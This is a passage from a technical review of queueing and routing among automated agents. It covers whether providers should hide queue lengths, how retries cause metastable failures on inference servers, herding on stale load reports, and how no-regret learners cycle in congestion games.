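The provider prefers to hide the queue in both cases. With a reward of 5, hiding also raises welfare, because if the queue were visible, the provider would charge a price that only agents who find the server idle would pay. With a reward of 10, hiding lowers welfare. Hassin (1986), in *Consumer Information in Markets with Random Product Quality*, found that a regulator who cannot control prices should sometimes forbid providers to hide the queue, but should never encourage hiding when the provider prefers to show it. *Equilibrium, social welfare, and revenue in an infinite-server queue* (2022) reports a similar conflict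 for a system with unlimited servers, where under some conditions publishing the number of customers raises welfare but lowers the operator's revenue.

### Agents that try again

All these models assume that a refused agent goes away. At an arrival rate of 2, a server with the limit of two refuses 57 per cent of agents. If they all kept trying until they were served, the server would face twice the work it can do, and the number of retrying agents would grow indefinitely.

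Retries add the most load when a system is already failing. If each attempt fails with probability p and an agent retries up to three times, it makes 1 + p + p² + p³ attempts on average, which is 1.42 at p = 0.3 and 1.88 at p = 0.5. The increase compounds when services call one another in a chain and each retries its own failed calls. For a chain of three, *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) puts the load on the last service at up to 2.85 times normal for p = 0.3 and 6.59 times for p = 0.5.

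Retries can keep a system overloaded after the original cause has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021) introduced this class of failure, known as metastable failure. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examined 22 cases at 11 organisations and found that retries sustained more than half of the publicly reported ones. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade were metastable failures. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second receives 700. A disturbance cuts its capacity to 600, clients retry, and the load doubles to 1,400, so the service stays overloaded even after its full capacity returns.

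In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) produced the same kind of failure on an inference server. They sent it requests at 60 per cent of its capacity, raised the rate to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, then returned to 60 per cent for 12 minutes. Clients gave up on an attempt after 120 seconds. Without retries, the server recovered eight to nine minutes after the surge. When clients retried up to three times, none of the requests that arrived in those 12 minutes got a response. Each request led to four attempts, which raised the load from 60 to 240 per cent of capacity.

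Stopping work on abandoned requests did not restore service either. Across three language models, 13 to 38 per cent of the requests sent after the surge got an answer. On the model that Zhang and Wang traced in detail, a typical retry reached the processor less than half a second before its client gave up again, at the 120-second timeout. All three models recovered from a smaller surge, at 1.5 times capacity, despite retries. That surge left a backlog of about 54 seconds, well within the timeout, while the larger one left about 182 seconds.

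A shorter queue can prevent the problem by refusing requests that would time out anyway. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 5, from clients that wait 5 seconds and retry up to five times. After a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second, the system stayed overloaded if the queue could hold 150 requests but recovered if it could hold only 35. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, three times as long as clients wait, while a queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds.

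Showing agents the queue could have a similar effect, since an agent that knew it would time out could postpone its request. Zhang and Wang tested a control that refused most retries and sent a Retry-After header estimating the wait. Clients gave up if the estimate exceeded 120 seconds. Service recovered, but the test does not separate the effect of the estimate from that of the refusals. Capping the server's queue at 100 requests also restored service, and it sent no estimate, though 477 requests in each run failed on all four attempts. Another control attached each retry to the attempt already in progress, so retries added almost no work. It delivered every request sent during and after the surge, though some were late.

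Agents that cannot see the queue may also retry at the same moment. In *ContinuityBench* (2026), 100 simultaneous requests moved from a failed provider to a backup whose limit could be as low as 15 requests a minute. The refused requests all returned exactly two seconds later, which kept the backup over its limit. Randomly varying the delay spread the retries out.

Researchers disagree about how much it helps to lengthen the wait between retries. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, report that doubling the wait after each failure eliminates the retry storm in their model, and that serving first attempts before retries also eliminates it, with less delay. *RetryGuard* (2025) found that growing and randomised waits still left large numbers of retries throughout a long overload, while a cap on the number of retries reduced them. The results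 may differ because new demand in the first model falls back below capacity after the surge, so the server can catch up once retries slow down.

Agents have good reason to persist, because a failed request can ruin a whole task. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) ran 11 coding agents at once on one Anthropic account, and three crashed from connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each. In the queueing model, the reward for a request late in a task includes all the work that would otherwise be lost, so the agent will join even a very long queue. In simulations of the same workload, 82 per cent of agents still failed when simultaneous requests were limited, because the agents had no way to recover from an error. According to Agyemang and colleagues, all 11 original agents would have finished if they had started five seconds apart.

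## Load reports that are out of date

A load report takes time to collect, publish and read, and the agents that act on it change the load it describes. When many agents act on the same old report, they all go to the endpoint that was least busy when the report was made and overload it while the others empty. Engineers call this herding. They often accept old reports anyway because, as Brooker (2012) explains in a blog post, constantly sharing exact load among many sources adds a lot of overhead and a cached copy is tempting.

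### A board that refreshes every ten seconds

Suppose two endpoints can each serve 50 requests a second, and 80 requests arrive each second. A public board shows both queues and refreshes every 10 seconds. If every agent goes to the endpoint with the shorter posted queue, that endpoint receives 80 requests a second and serves 50, so its backlog reaches 300 by the next refresh. The board then shows a shorter queue at the other endpoint, so every agent switches to it and it builds up the same backlog. During those 10 seconds, the first endpoint clears its backlog in 6 seconds and is idle for the other 4.

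A request that arrives t seconds after a refresh waits 0.6t seconds, so the mean added wait is 3 seconds. Without the board, agents would split evenly at random and each endpoint would receive 40 requests a second. A request would then spend an average of 1/(50 − 40) = 0.1 seconds at its endpoint, including 0.08 seconds of waiting. Even a perfectly current board could not reduce the wait below 0.036 seconds, which is the wait when a single queue feeds both endpoints. Load information can therefore save at most about 0.04 seconds here, but it adds nearly 3 seconds when agents misuse it.

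This loss arises because the agents are not in equilibrium. The price of anarchy is 1 for identical endpoints, so agents in equilibrium would have no such loss. The queue at the other endpoint falls by 50 a second, so from 3.75 seconds after each refresh an agent would wait less by ignoring the board. If all agents worked this out, they would use the named endpoint for 3.75 seconds, until the queues were equal, and then divide evenly between the two. The backlog would be gone 15 seconds after the report and would not return.

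The same pattern appears on roads. *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) describes an earlier simulation of two identical routes in which travel times kept swinging back and forth, because each posted time was only as recent as the last car to finish the route. *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures* (2020) finds that internet traffic can also oscillate in this way around an even split, which is the equilibrium.

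### Comparing two servers at random

Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information?*, the standard analysis, simulates up to 100 identical servers whose loads are posted on a shared board. Requests arrive at random and take an average of one unit of time to serve. In one version the board refreshes every T units, in another it always runs T units behind, and in a third each server posts its own load at random times. Depending on the strategy, a request goes to a random server, to the one with the shortest posted queue among two or three random servers, or to the one with the shortest posted queue on the whole board.

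Choosing the server with the shortest queue works best when load reports are current. With even a small delay in the reports, it becomes worse than choosing a server at random, especially under heavy load. Picking two servers at random and choosing the one with the shorter queue works best over a wide range of delays and clearly beats comparing three, but a purely random choice works better once the reports are old enough.

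Sending each request to the less loaded of two randomly chosen servers works well because it limits how many requests go to the same server. With n servers, each one appears in only 2/n of the comparisons, so it receives at most twice the average traffic. At 90 per cent load, that is 1.8 requests per service time, so its queue grows by at most 0.8 requests per service time. If requests at the same load instead compare every server's reported queue, and a tenth of the servers show empty queues, those servers share all the traffic and receive 9 requests each per service time. At 50 per cent load, half the servers might be empty, and each would receive one request per service time, which it can handle.

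Herding also weakens when agents hold reports of different ages. Mitzenmacher gave each request a report of random age, with the same average age as before, and all the rules that use the board performed much better. Agents that arrived together now had different reports, some of them nearly current. So agents that fetch the board on their own schedules should herd less than agents that receive a broadcast at the same moment.

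A selfish agent might still read every server's load on the board while others compare only two servers. Mitzenmacher tested this with 100 servers at 90 per cent load, where choosing a server at random gives an average time of 10.

| Age of report (service times) | Share using the whole board | Average time, two choices | Average time, whole board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.22 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 25% | 3.26 | 3.03 |
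| 5 | 1% | 4.96 | 4.67 |
| 5 | 5% | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| 5 | 25% | 5.71 | 7.16 |
| 10 | 1% | 6.81 | 6.89 |
| 10 | 25% | 8.24 | 10.94 |

When reports are 5 service times old, reading the whole board stops being an advantage once about 5 per cent of agents do it. The average time is then only 2 per cent higher than if no agents did. Agents that compare their results under the two rules would therefore stop switching to the whole board long before all of them used it. Agents with deadlines might keep switching beyond that point, because when reports are 10 service times old and few agents read the whole board, those that do have a slightly longer average time but less variation.

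### Using the age of a report

*Interpreting Stale Load Information* (Dahlin, 1998) argues that picking two servers at random and using the less loaded one discards useful information when load reports are fresh and relies on the reports too much when they are old. In one of Mitzenmacher's workloads with 100 servers, choosing the server with the lowest reported load of all 100 outperforms this two-choice method by more than 70 per cent if the reports refresh more often than every 0.1 service times, but it soon falls far behind as the refresh interval grows. Choosing one server at random, without using the reports, overtakes the two-choice method when the interval reaches 36 service times and is twice as good at 100.

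In Dahlin's method, an agent uses each server's last reported queue, the age of the report and the arrival rate to calculate what share of requests each server should receive for the queues to be equal by the next refresh. The agent then picks a server at random, using those shares as the probabilities.

The two endpoints again have posted queues of 300 and 0, and 800 more requests will arrive in the next 10 seconds. That makes 1,100 requests in total, so each endpoint should have handled or queued 550 by the end. The first already has 300 and should get 250 of the new requests, or 31 per cent, while the second gets the other 69 per cent. Both then finish the period with a queue of 50. If the board refreshed every 3.75 seconds or faster, all the new requests would go to the second endpoint. If it refreshed every 100 seconds, the split would be almost even, at 48 and 52 per cent.

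In Dahlin's simulations, the method matched the most aggressive rules on fresh reports, beat the alternatives by up to 60 per cent on moderately old ones, and did no worse than random choice on very old ones. It can perform badly if agents misjudge the age of the reports or the arrival rate. An agent that can see only its own traffic would have to get the arrival rate from the provider.

Mitzenmacher tested a simpler correction, in which each arriving request adds one to the posted queue length of the server it joins, while departures appear only at the next refresh. When there were many servers and refreshes were rare, this worked better than picking two servers at random and joining the one with the shorter posted queue. Engineers had already used much the same idea to stop herding in TranSend, a web system from the 1990s.

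Nobody has found the best rule for every delay. *Randomized Routing to Remote Queues* (2025) notes that the question was published as an open problem in 2019. With two servers and a delay of one time unit, joining the queue with the shortest expected length is optimal under certain assumptions, but not with longer delays. *An approximate analysis of load balancing using stale state information* says that this rule, too, can degrade performance.

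Agents with long tasks may reconsider their endpoint only occasionally. Fischer and Vöcking (2005), in *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information*, study small agents that occasionally sample another path and may switch to it if it looks faster. In their later work, the steepness of the latency functions and the maximum age of the information determine how hard it is to avoid oscillation.

A simplified case with two identical endpoints helps explain why. Suppose latency rises by a seconds per unit of load and one endpoint has D more units than the other, so the posted gap in latency is aD. If agents leave the slower endpoint at a rate of k times the posted gap, they move kaDT units in a refresh interval of T, and the difference in load becomes D(1 − 2kaT). With each refresh, the size of this difference shrinks if kaT is below 1 and grows if kaT is above 1. Latency rises steeply near saturation,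 which makes a large, so agents must switch more slowly or get fresher reports to keep the difference from growing.

### Many dispatchers and language-model routers

Large services usually run many dispatchers, programs that each assign some of the incoming requests to servers. Diwan, Raghavan and Upfal (2026) simulated 1,000 queues at 95 per cent load in *Balanced allocation*. The table gives the average number of jobs per queue.

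| Servers compared | Current reports | Reports about 1 service time old | Reports about 5 service times old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random choice) | 18.75 | 19.11 | 18.87 |
| 2 | 3.24 | 3.84 | 5.88 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 3.40 | 6.57 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 3.40 | 7.42 |

The small differences in the first row are statistical noise, because a random choice uses no reports. Comparing four servers works best when reports are current, but when reports are 5 service times old, it produces queues 26 per cent longer than comparing two. All three comparisons still do far better than choosing at random.

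*Learning Mean-Field Control for Delayed Information Load Balancing in Large Queuing Systems* (Tahir, Cui and Koeppl, 2022) used reinforcement learning to find a shared rule for as many as a million clients and 1,000 queues. Each client saw two random queues and could choose either with some probability. When updates were more than two service times apart, the learned rule lost fewer requests than always joining the shorter queue. It also lost fewer than a random choice at every interval tested, from 1 to 10 service times. The queues held at most five requests each, and the study measured lost requests instead of delay.

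Independent dispatchers can herd even when their load information is current, because each one ignores the requests the others are about to send. *Distributed Dispatching in the Parallel Server Model* (2020) introduces a rule in which each dispatcher takes the others into account and chooses servers probabilistically, so that performance improves as dispatchers get more information. *Stochastic Coordination in Heterogeneous Load Balancing Systems* (2021) extends the approach to servers of different speeds, and notes that modern production systems instead prevent herding by showing each dispatcher only a random subset of the queues.

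It can also help if dispatchers have different views of the load. In *Asymptotically Optimal Load Balancing in Large-scale Heterogeneous Systems with Multiple Dispatchers* (2020), each dispatcher keeps its own rough estimates, so different dispatchers pick different queues, most of them fairly short. Vargaftik, Keslassy and Orda propose a similar scheme with occasional updates. In Google's Prequal, clients probe a few random servers and reuse the answers. Wydrowski, Kleinberg and colleagues, who describe Prequal in *Load is not what you should balance* (2024), report that it runs on YouTube.

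Most routers for language-model servers send each request to the server that appears best. *SMetric* (2026) reports that existing schedulers score every server by its load and cached text and pick the one with the best score, a variant of joining the shortest queue. Uneven load is especially wasteful where several servers must finish each step together, because the rest wait for the busiest one. *Tackling the Data-Parallel Load Balancing Bottleneck in LLM Serving* (2026) cites a finding that production systems lose more than 40 per cent of processor time to this waiting.

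A single router benefits greatly from fresh load data. *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026) describes a test in which llm-d, an open-source system, distributed requests over 20 servers with hardware from three vendors. At the highest load, the time to first token was 6.8 seconds, compared with 36.4 seconds when requests went to each server in turn. Taking turns also ignores differences in hardware speed, so load data accounts for only part of the gap. *HW-Router* (2026) reports latency 3.4 to 3.9 times lower than with two routers that choose models without live load data.

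A single router can count the requests it has just sent, whereas independent agents cannot count one another's. But the router can become a bottleneck. The llm-d test ended because the router ran out of processing power while the servers still had capacity. Adding routers would relieve the bottleneck, but they could then herd like any other group of dispatchers.

### Remedies compared

In the example with two endpoints and a 10-second board, hiding the board cuts the mean wait from 3 seconds to 0.08 seconds. But it slows recovery when one endpoint has a real backlog, perhaps after an outage. With 300 requests queued at one endpoint and none at the other, an even split clears the backlog in 30 seconds. Agents that use the report well clear it in 15 seconds and halve the total waiting time.

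Refreshing faster reduces herding in proportion. With a refresh every second, the mean wait is about 0.3 seconds, still longer than with no board. But faster refreshing also sends more requests to the servers. In the GitHub issue *Default refresh metrics interval could be too low*, about a gateway for inference servers, the developer spacewander (2025) calculates that 20 gateways refreshing every 50 milliseconds would send each server 400 requests for load data a second. In a related discussion, spacewander points out that if one server fails to answer, a gateway could be left with data several seconds old.

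Noise helps only if each agent gets a different error. In the example, the named endpoint stays within its capacity if at most 50 of the 80 requests go there, so each agent's private report should name it no more than 62.5 per cent of the time. The same error on a public board would still send every agent to the same endpoint. If the board named one endpoint twice in a row, that endpoint's backlog would double to 600. Coarse reports can still be useful. When Diwan and colleagues treated queues that differed by no more than 10 jobs as equal, comparing two servers gave an average queue of 7.16, far longer than with exact reports but well below the 19 from choosing a server at random.

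Showing each agent only a random subset of endpoints limits the damage from out-of-date load reports when there are many endpoints. Suppose ten endpoints can each handle 50 requests a second, and agents send 400 requests a second in total. If a shared report sent every agent to the same endpoint, that endpoint would have a backlog of 3,500 requests after 10 seconds. If each agent saw only a random pair, no endpoint would receive more than 80 requests a second, and its backlog would grow by no more than 300 in the same time.

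Publishing probabilities combines the strengths of hiding and showing load. When the queues are equal, Dahlin's method splits requests evenly, as hiding the load does, and after an outage it sends more requests to the emptier endpoint. However, some agents can still gain by ignoring the probabilities. With queues of 300 and 0, the second endpoint has the shorter queue for the whole 10 seconds, so the 31 per cent of agents assigned to the first would each do better by switching. Agents that know how the queues are changing could all join the second endpoint until the queues are equal without increasing the total wait, because both endpoints stay busy. If they all pick the endpoint with the higher probability for the full 10 seconds, they herd again. A provider can avoid this by making the random draw itself and giving each agent only the result.

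### How old is too old

How long a report stays useful depends on how many requests arrive before the next one. Suppose each of n endpoints would have load ρ under an even split, and the board names one winner every T service times. The winner receives nρ requests per service time and completes one, so the mean wait there is at least (nρ − 1)T/2. With a random choice it is ρ/(1 − ρ). Hiding is therefore better once T exceeds

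2ρ / ((1 − ρ)(nρ − 1)),

and possibly sooner, since the formula leaves out random fluctuations in the winner's queue.

| Endpoints | Refresh interval beyond which hiding is better, 80% load | Same, 95% load |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 service times | 42 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The limit rises with load because a random choice performs badly near capacity. *Load Balancing Policies in Heterogeneous Systems* (Luo and Zubeldia, 2025) proves a related result for a fixed number of servers as load approaches capacity. Certain rules keep their best possible delay as long as the refresh interval grows more slowly than 1/√ε, where ε is the spare capacity.

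If agents compare two random endpoints, the limit is much higher, at 36 service times in the workload that Dahlin cites. If they weight reports correctly by age, hiding never becomes clearly better, because their choices approach an even split anyway as the reports get older.

For an inference server that processes requests in batches, the service time in these formulas is the average interval between completed requests, not the time one request takes. An endpoint that completes 50 requests a second has a service time of 0.02 seconds, even if each answer takes 10 seconds to generate. With two such endpoints at 80 per cent load, the limit of 13 service times is about a quarter of a second. The limit is less strict well below saturation, because a server with room in its batch can absorb a small herd with little delay. A marketplace feed that summarises latency over 30 minutes, such as OpenRouter's,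 is much too old to show current queues, but it can still identify a consistently slow endpoint.

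## Agents that learn the load from their own response times

Agents can estimate hidden load from their own response times, so the effect of hiding it depends on how quickly they learn and how long the hidden conditions last.

### What response times reveal

In the simple queue, the standard deviation of response times equals their mean. An average of n independent response times is typically off by a fraction 1/√n, which is 10 per cent after 100 requests. For the earlier endpoint that serves 10 requests a second, that is usually accurate enough to tell a load of 5 (averaging 0.20 seconds) from a load of 6 (0.25 seconds). Requests sent close together encounter nearly the same queue, so each adds less information. An agent also learns nothing about endpoints it doesn't use, so it has to send them some requests to find out their load.

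An agent's past response times help it choose an endpoint only if conditions persist from one request to the next. In the earlier example, one endpoint answers in 1 second and a broken one takes 100 seconds. If the broken endpoint is picked at random for each request, past delays don't help an uninformed agent choose, and it waits 50.5 seconds on average. If each fault lasts for 100 of the agent's requests, the agent can switch after one slow answer, and its average wait falls to about 1.5 seconds.

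Learning also removes the benefit of hiding load information. When Pigou's two endpoints swap latencies at random, uninformed agents divide equally between them, which cuts the delay by a quarter. But if the endpoints swap only once a day, agents soon learn which one is fast and crowd onto it as informed agents would.

### Two ways to learn

An agent that sees only its own delays can keep an estimate Q of the delay at each endpoint. After a request that takes c seconds, it updates the estimate for the endpoint it used:

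new Q = old Q + α(c − old Q).

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, a response that takes 0.45 seconds raises an estimate from 0.25 to 0.27 seconds. The agent usually chooses the endpoint with the lowest estimate, but occasionally picks one at random to explore. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) uses this rule, a simple form of reinforcement learning, to study route choice.

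An agent that sees the delays at all endpoints can use multiplicative weights instead. It multiplies its probability of choosing each endpoint by (1 − ε)^c, where c is that endpoint's latest delay and ε is the learning rate, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two endpoints, each with a probability of 50 per cent, take 1 and 3 seconds. The probabilities become 55 and 45 per cent.

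A variant called EXP3 needs only the agent's own delays. It divides each delay by the probability that the agent would choose that endpoint, and records zero for the endpoints it didn't choose. Endpoints the agent rarely tries therefore get infrequent but large updates, and the estimates are correct on average.

### The guarantee for no-regret learners

An agent's regret is its average delay minus the average delay it would have had if it had always used the single endpoint that turned out best. A no-regret learner's regret shrinks towards zero or below over time. Multiplicative weights and EXP3 have this property if the learning rate falls at a suitable pace.

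The earlier proof of the 5/2 bound for atomic agents uses the equilibrium assumption only once, to show that no agent would gain by switching to the choice the planner would give it. A no-regret learner meets the same condition on average over time, because its regret is measured against every fixed choice, including the planner's. Roughgarden turned this observation into a general guarantee, known as the smoothness argument, which Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) restate in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*.

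A game is smooth, with constants λ and μ, if the following holds for any arrangement of agents. Let each agent in turn, on its own, try the planner's choice while the others stay put, and add up the costs that the agents would have. The sum is at most λ times the planner's cost plus μ times the current cost. With affine latency, λ is 5/3 and μ is 1/3. Averaging over time gives

average cost ≤ 5/3 × planner's cost + 1/3 × average cost + total regret.

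The average cost is therefore at most 5/2 times the planner's cost plus 3/2 times the total regret, and the regret term vanishes in the long run. The general form of the factor 5/2 is λ/(1 − μ).

Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett proved in 2006 that no-regret learning brings traffic close to the Wardrop equilibrium when each agent is negligibly small. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) summarises a similar result, in which traffic is near equilibrium on all but a small fraction of days. If latency is affine, average latency in the long run is then at most 4/3 of the lowest achievable average.

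These proofs do not depend on how an agent achieves low regret, so the worst-case limits are the same whether it sees every endpoint's delay or only the delay of the one it used. Hiding the other delays slows learning, however. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) quotes a standard bound for multiplicative weights, under which average regret after T rounds with k endpoints is at most 2√(ln k / T) times the largest possible delay. With ten endpoints, the bound falls to 1 per cent of that delay after about 92,000 rounds. The corresponding bound for EXP3, which uses only the agent's own delays, is larger by a factor of roughly √k, so the same guarantee takes about ten times as many rounds. An agent that sends one request a second completes only 3,600 rounds in an hour, though agents may learn much faster in practice than these bounds guarantee.

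The two kinds of feedback have the same upper limit on delay, but their actual delays may differ because each can fall anywhere below that limit.

### What the guarantee requires

The learning rate has to fall over time, and agents have to play essentially the same game in every round. Regret compares an agent's results with those of always using the same endpoint, so it does not measure what the agent loses by failing to adapt when conditions change. If the broken endpoint changes at random with every request, an agent that waits 50.5 seconds on average has no regret, because neither endpoint was better overall.

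The 5/2 limit also depends on the form of the latency function. Suppose a machine takes 1 second for a single task, and each additional task adds 2 seconds, one of them for setup. Its latency for x tasks is then 2x − 1 seconds. This function is linear and positive for any number of tasks, but its constant is negative. Piliouras and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy has no upper limit once such functions are allowed, even for two agents with two options each. A latency curve fitted to measurements can easily have a negative constant.

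Even where the guarantee applies, agents can keep making bad choices. *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* (2016) explains that no-regret learning in general leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint choices in which no agent would gain by committing to one fixed choice in advance. Piliouras and colleagues construct no-regret learners, in a congestion game with linear latency, that reach such a pattern even though every agent makes a strictly dominated choice in every round, meaning that some alternative is better whatever the others do. They had to pick the learning rules adversarially to get this result.

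*Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* proposes other rules, some of which converge to equilibrium even if agents see only their own costs. *Taming the Exponential Action Set* (2023) credits a 2022 paper with the first bound on the speed of convergence that does not grow exponentially with the number of resources, for agents that see only the costs of the resources they use.

### Learners that overreact

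Agents that keep a fixed learning rate may never settle. Chotibut and colleagues show this for small agents that all use multiplicative weights and see the previous round's delay at every endpoint. Suppose two identical endpoints each take 2x seconds to respond when carrying a share x of the traffic. At equilibrium the traffic divides equally and every agent waits 1 second, which is also the planner's optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1.

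If the first endpoint carries a share x in one round, its share in the next is

x / (x + (1 − x)·e^(a(x − 1/2))).

The number a measures how strongly agents react. It is proportional to total demand and, when ε is small, to ε. If nearly all agents are on one endpoint, the rule divides each agent's odds of choosing that endpoint again by e^(a/2).

With a = 4, a 60–40 split becomes almost exactly even after one round. With a = 12, the first endpoint's share goes from 60 per cent to 31, then 81, then 9, and eventually alternates between 7 and 93. Agents settle at the even split only if a is at most 8.

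| Strength of reaction, a | Share on the first endpoint in the long run | Average wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 9 | alternates between 22% and 78% | 1.30 |
| 12 | alternates between 7% and 93% | 1.74 |
| 20 | alternates between 1% and 99% | 1.97 |

Agents whose learning rule works well at one level of demand can start to cycle at a slightly higher one, because a grows with demand. If demand rises by one-eighth, a rises from 8 to 9, and the average wait is then 30 per cent above the optimum for the new level of demand.

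The cycle is the same herding that a load board one round out of date causes. It does not contradict the guarantee, because these agents have regret. Each endpoint is nearly empty in one round and crowded in the next, so an agent that always used the same one would wait 1 second on average. The learners wait longer because most of them are on the crowded endpoint in every round. They cannot detect the problem by comparing the endpoints' average delays, because those are equal.

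If one endpoint carries more traffic than the other at equilibrium, traffic becomes chaotic when a is large enough. It can then follow cycles of every length as well as paths that never repeat, and some paths keep coming arbitrarily close together and moving apart again.

#### How general the problem is

Two agents are enough to produce a cycle. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) points out that if two agents share an endpoint and both switch to the other at once, they will keep moving back and forth together. The paper also proves that multiplicative weights can cycle in the same game at a very high learning rate, equivalent to a = 10.

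Agents avoid this if they multiply each probability by 1 − εc instead of (1 − ε)^c. They then converge to equilibrium in every congestion game with finitely many agents, even if their learning rates are fixed and different. In the two-agent game at the same learning rate, this linear rule reacts to small differences near equilibrium with a strength of about 4, well below the threshold of 8. However, each agent must know its expected cost for every option and keep ε below one over the largest possible cost, so it has to learn more slowly in a larger system with higher possible delays.

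*Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) reports that earlier work found chaos can persist even when agents have different learning rates or adjust their rates as they learn.

A falling learning rate restores the guarantee, but possibly only after a very long time. Chotibut and colleagues show that if the learning rate falls as 1/√n after n rounds, demand growing in proportion to √n is enough to keep the system unstable forever. They also cite simulations by Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan in which 20 mobile devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and EXP3 failed to settle and did worse than simple greedy rules. The devices using EXP3 did not see the other networks' delays, so hiding those delays did not make learning work well either.

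The cycles do much more harm when latency rises more steeply with load. Piliouras and colleagues analyse two identical endpoints with latency x^p, where the price of anarchy is again 1. As agents react more strongly, average latency approaches 2^p times the optimum, or twice the optimum for p = 1 and 16 times for p = 4.

Piliouras and colleagues argue from results like these that researchers should judge a system by where learning leads, because the price of anarchy can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. It can be too pessimistic because the bad equilibria that make the 5/2 bound tight are unstable. In the three-agent example where each agent uses three resources at a cost of 5, learners that steadily reduce the game's potential (the total from Rosenthal's proof) move away from the bad equilibrium after almost any small disturbance. The price of anarchy can be too optimistic because it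 leaves out the cost of cycles.

The analysis also suggests a drawback of hiding total demand. Agents can settle quickly if they use the right learning rate, but to calculate it they need to know how many agents there are and how steeply latency rises with load. An agent without this information has to guess, and too high a guess can set off a cycle.

### When exploration or less feedback lowers congestion

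Departing from equilibrium can reduce delay when the equilibrium wastes capacity, but if the equilibrium is optimal it can only add delay. In Pigou's example, suppose each agent chooses an endpoint at random a tenth of the time and otherwise uses the fast one. The slow endpoint then gets 5 per cent of the traffic, and the average delay falls from 1 second to 0.9525. But each agent would do slightly better by exploring less, since the fast endpoint is now quicker than the slow one.

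Carissimo and colleagues find a larger effect in the Braess network. They simulated 100 agents that used the own-cost rule for 100,000 rounds and explored 1 per cent of the time. At equilibrium in their version of the network, every agent takes the crossing route and has a travel time of 2, compared with 1.5 without that route.

With a high learning rate, the agents do not stay at this equilibrium. Once the crossing route is crowded, many abandon it at about the same time, and travel times drop. Those who left still expect the route to be slow, and discover the improvement only when they happen to explore. They return gradually, congestion builds up, and the cycle repeats. The average travel time over the cycle is below the equilibrium level, and is lowest when α is between about 0.6 and 0.8.

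Feedback about all the routes removes this delay. When agents updated their estimates for unused routes as quickly as their estimate for the route they took, the cycles disappeared and average travel time rose. Yet each agent did better by using the extra feedback, whatever the others did. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that a system designer should not share this information and might even look for ways to stop agents from sharing it.

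This is evidence that hiding load can help even when agents learn, but it comes from a network where the equilibrium is a third slower than the optimum. The benefit also depends on learning rates that agents would not choose for themselves. When everyone else uses α = 0.6, a single agent does best with α near 0.01, because such a low rate averages out the fluctuations that the others cause. Carissimo and colleagues find no learning rate that every agent would keep if all the others used it, and report that agents who pick their own rates do little or no better than the equilibrium.

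### Learners that compete for queues

Retries carry congestion over from one round to the next. In *Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems*, Gaitonde and Tardos (2020) study agents with growing backlogs that each send one request per step to a server of their choice. A server attempts the oldest request it receives and returns the rest. Agents see only whether their own request succeeded.

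To keep every backlog from growing without limit, no-regret learners need at most twice the capacity that would be enough under central control, as Gaitonde and Tardos showed in *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems* (2020). They then proved that a factor of e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, is enough at equilibrium if agents are patient. A patient agent chooses a fixed probability of using each server to minimise the long-run growth of its backlog, instead of judging each server by its immediate success rate.

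An example with two agents shows the difference. Each receives 0.51 new requests per step on average. One server always succeeds and the other succeeds 49 per cent of the time. If both agents always use the good server, each completes half a request per step. Neither has any regret, because it would complete only 0.49 on the other server. But 1.02 requests arrive per step and the good server completes only 1, so the backlogs grow forever.

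If one agent uses the poor server in 5 per cent of steps, the servers together complete 1.0245 requests per step while both agents have a backlog, which is enough to keep up. The agent that makes this change also benefits, because its requests are older when it returns to the good server and so get priority over the other agent's.

The factor of 1.58 comes from a case where many agents choose at random among an equal number of identical servers. About 37 per cent of the servers (1/e) receive no request in a given step, so only 63 per cent of the capacity is in use, and 1/0.63 is about 1.58.

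Both results depend on serving the oldest request first. If servers choose at random among the requests they receive, Gaitonde and Tardos note that stability is not guaranteed even if spare capacity grows polynomially with the number of agents and the agents are patient. The factors also compare learners with central control, so they do not separate the harm done by hiding the queues from the harm done by selfish choice. An operator could still use the result by programming its agents to judge a server by the growth of their backlog.

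### Unequal learning speeds

When load is hidden, agents that learn at different speeds can end up with different delays. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) simulates 200 agents in two equal groups that start from different points and learn from their own travel times. It measures waste with the "Price of Learning", the expected total cost at a given time divided by the minimum total cost a planner could achieve.

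In a Braess network with two starting points, adding a link raises total travel time at equilibrium from 300 to 400, while the minimum a central planner could achieve stays at 300. When both groups of agents learned at the same rate, the total ended up between 300 and 400, and neither group had a lasting advantage. When one group learned up to five times as fast as the other, while the average rate stayed the same, the faster group had persistently shorter travel times. Total travel time hardly changed, so a provider that monitored only average latency would miss the gap between the groups.

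The researchers also modelled the Amsterdam metro, where the equilibrium is optimal. On the network as it was before and after the North–South line opened, the total cost eventually reached the optimum even when the groups learned at different rates, although this took thousands of rounds when the rates were very unequal. When the researchers added a hypothetical further line, some combinations of unequal rates kept the total cost permanently above the optimum.

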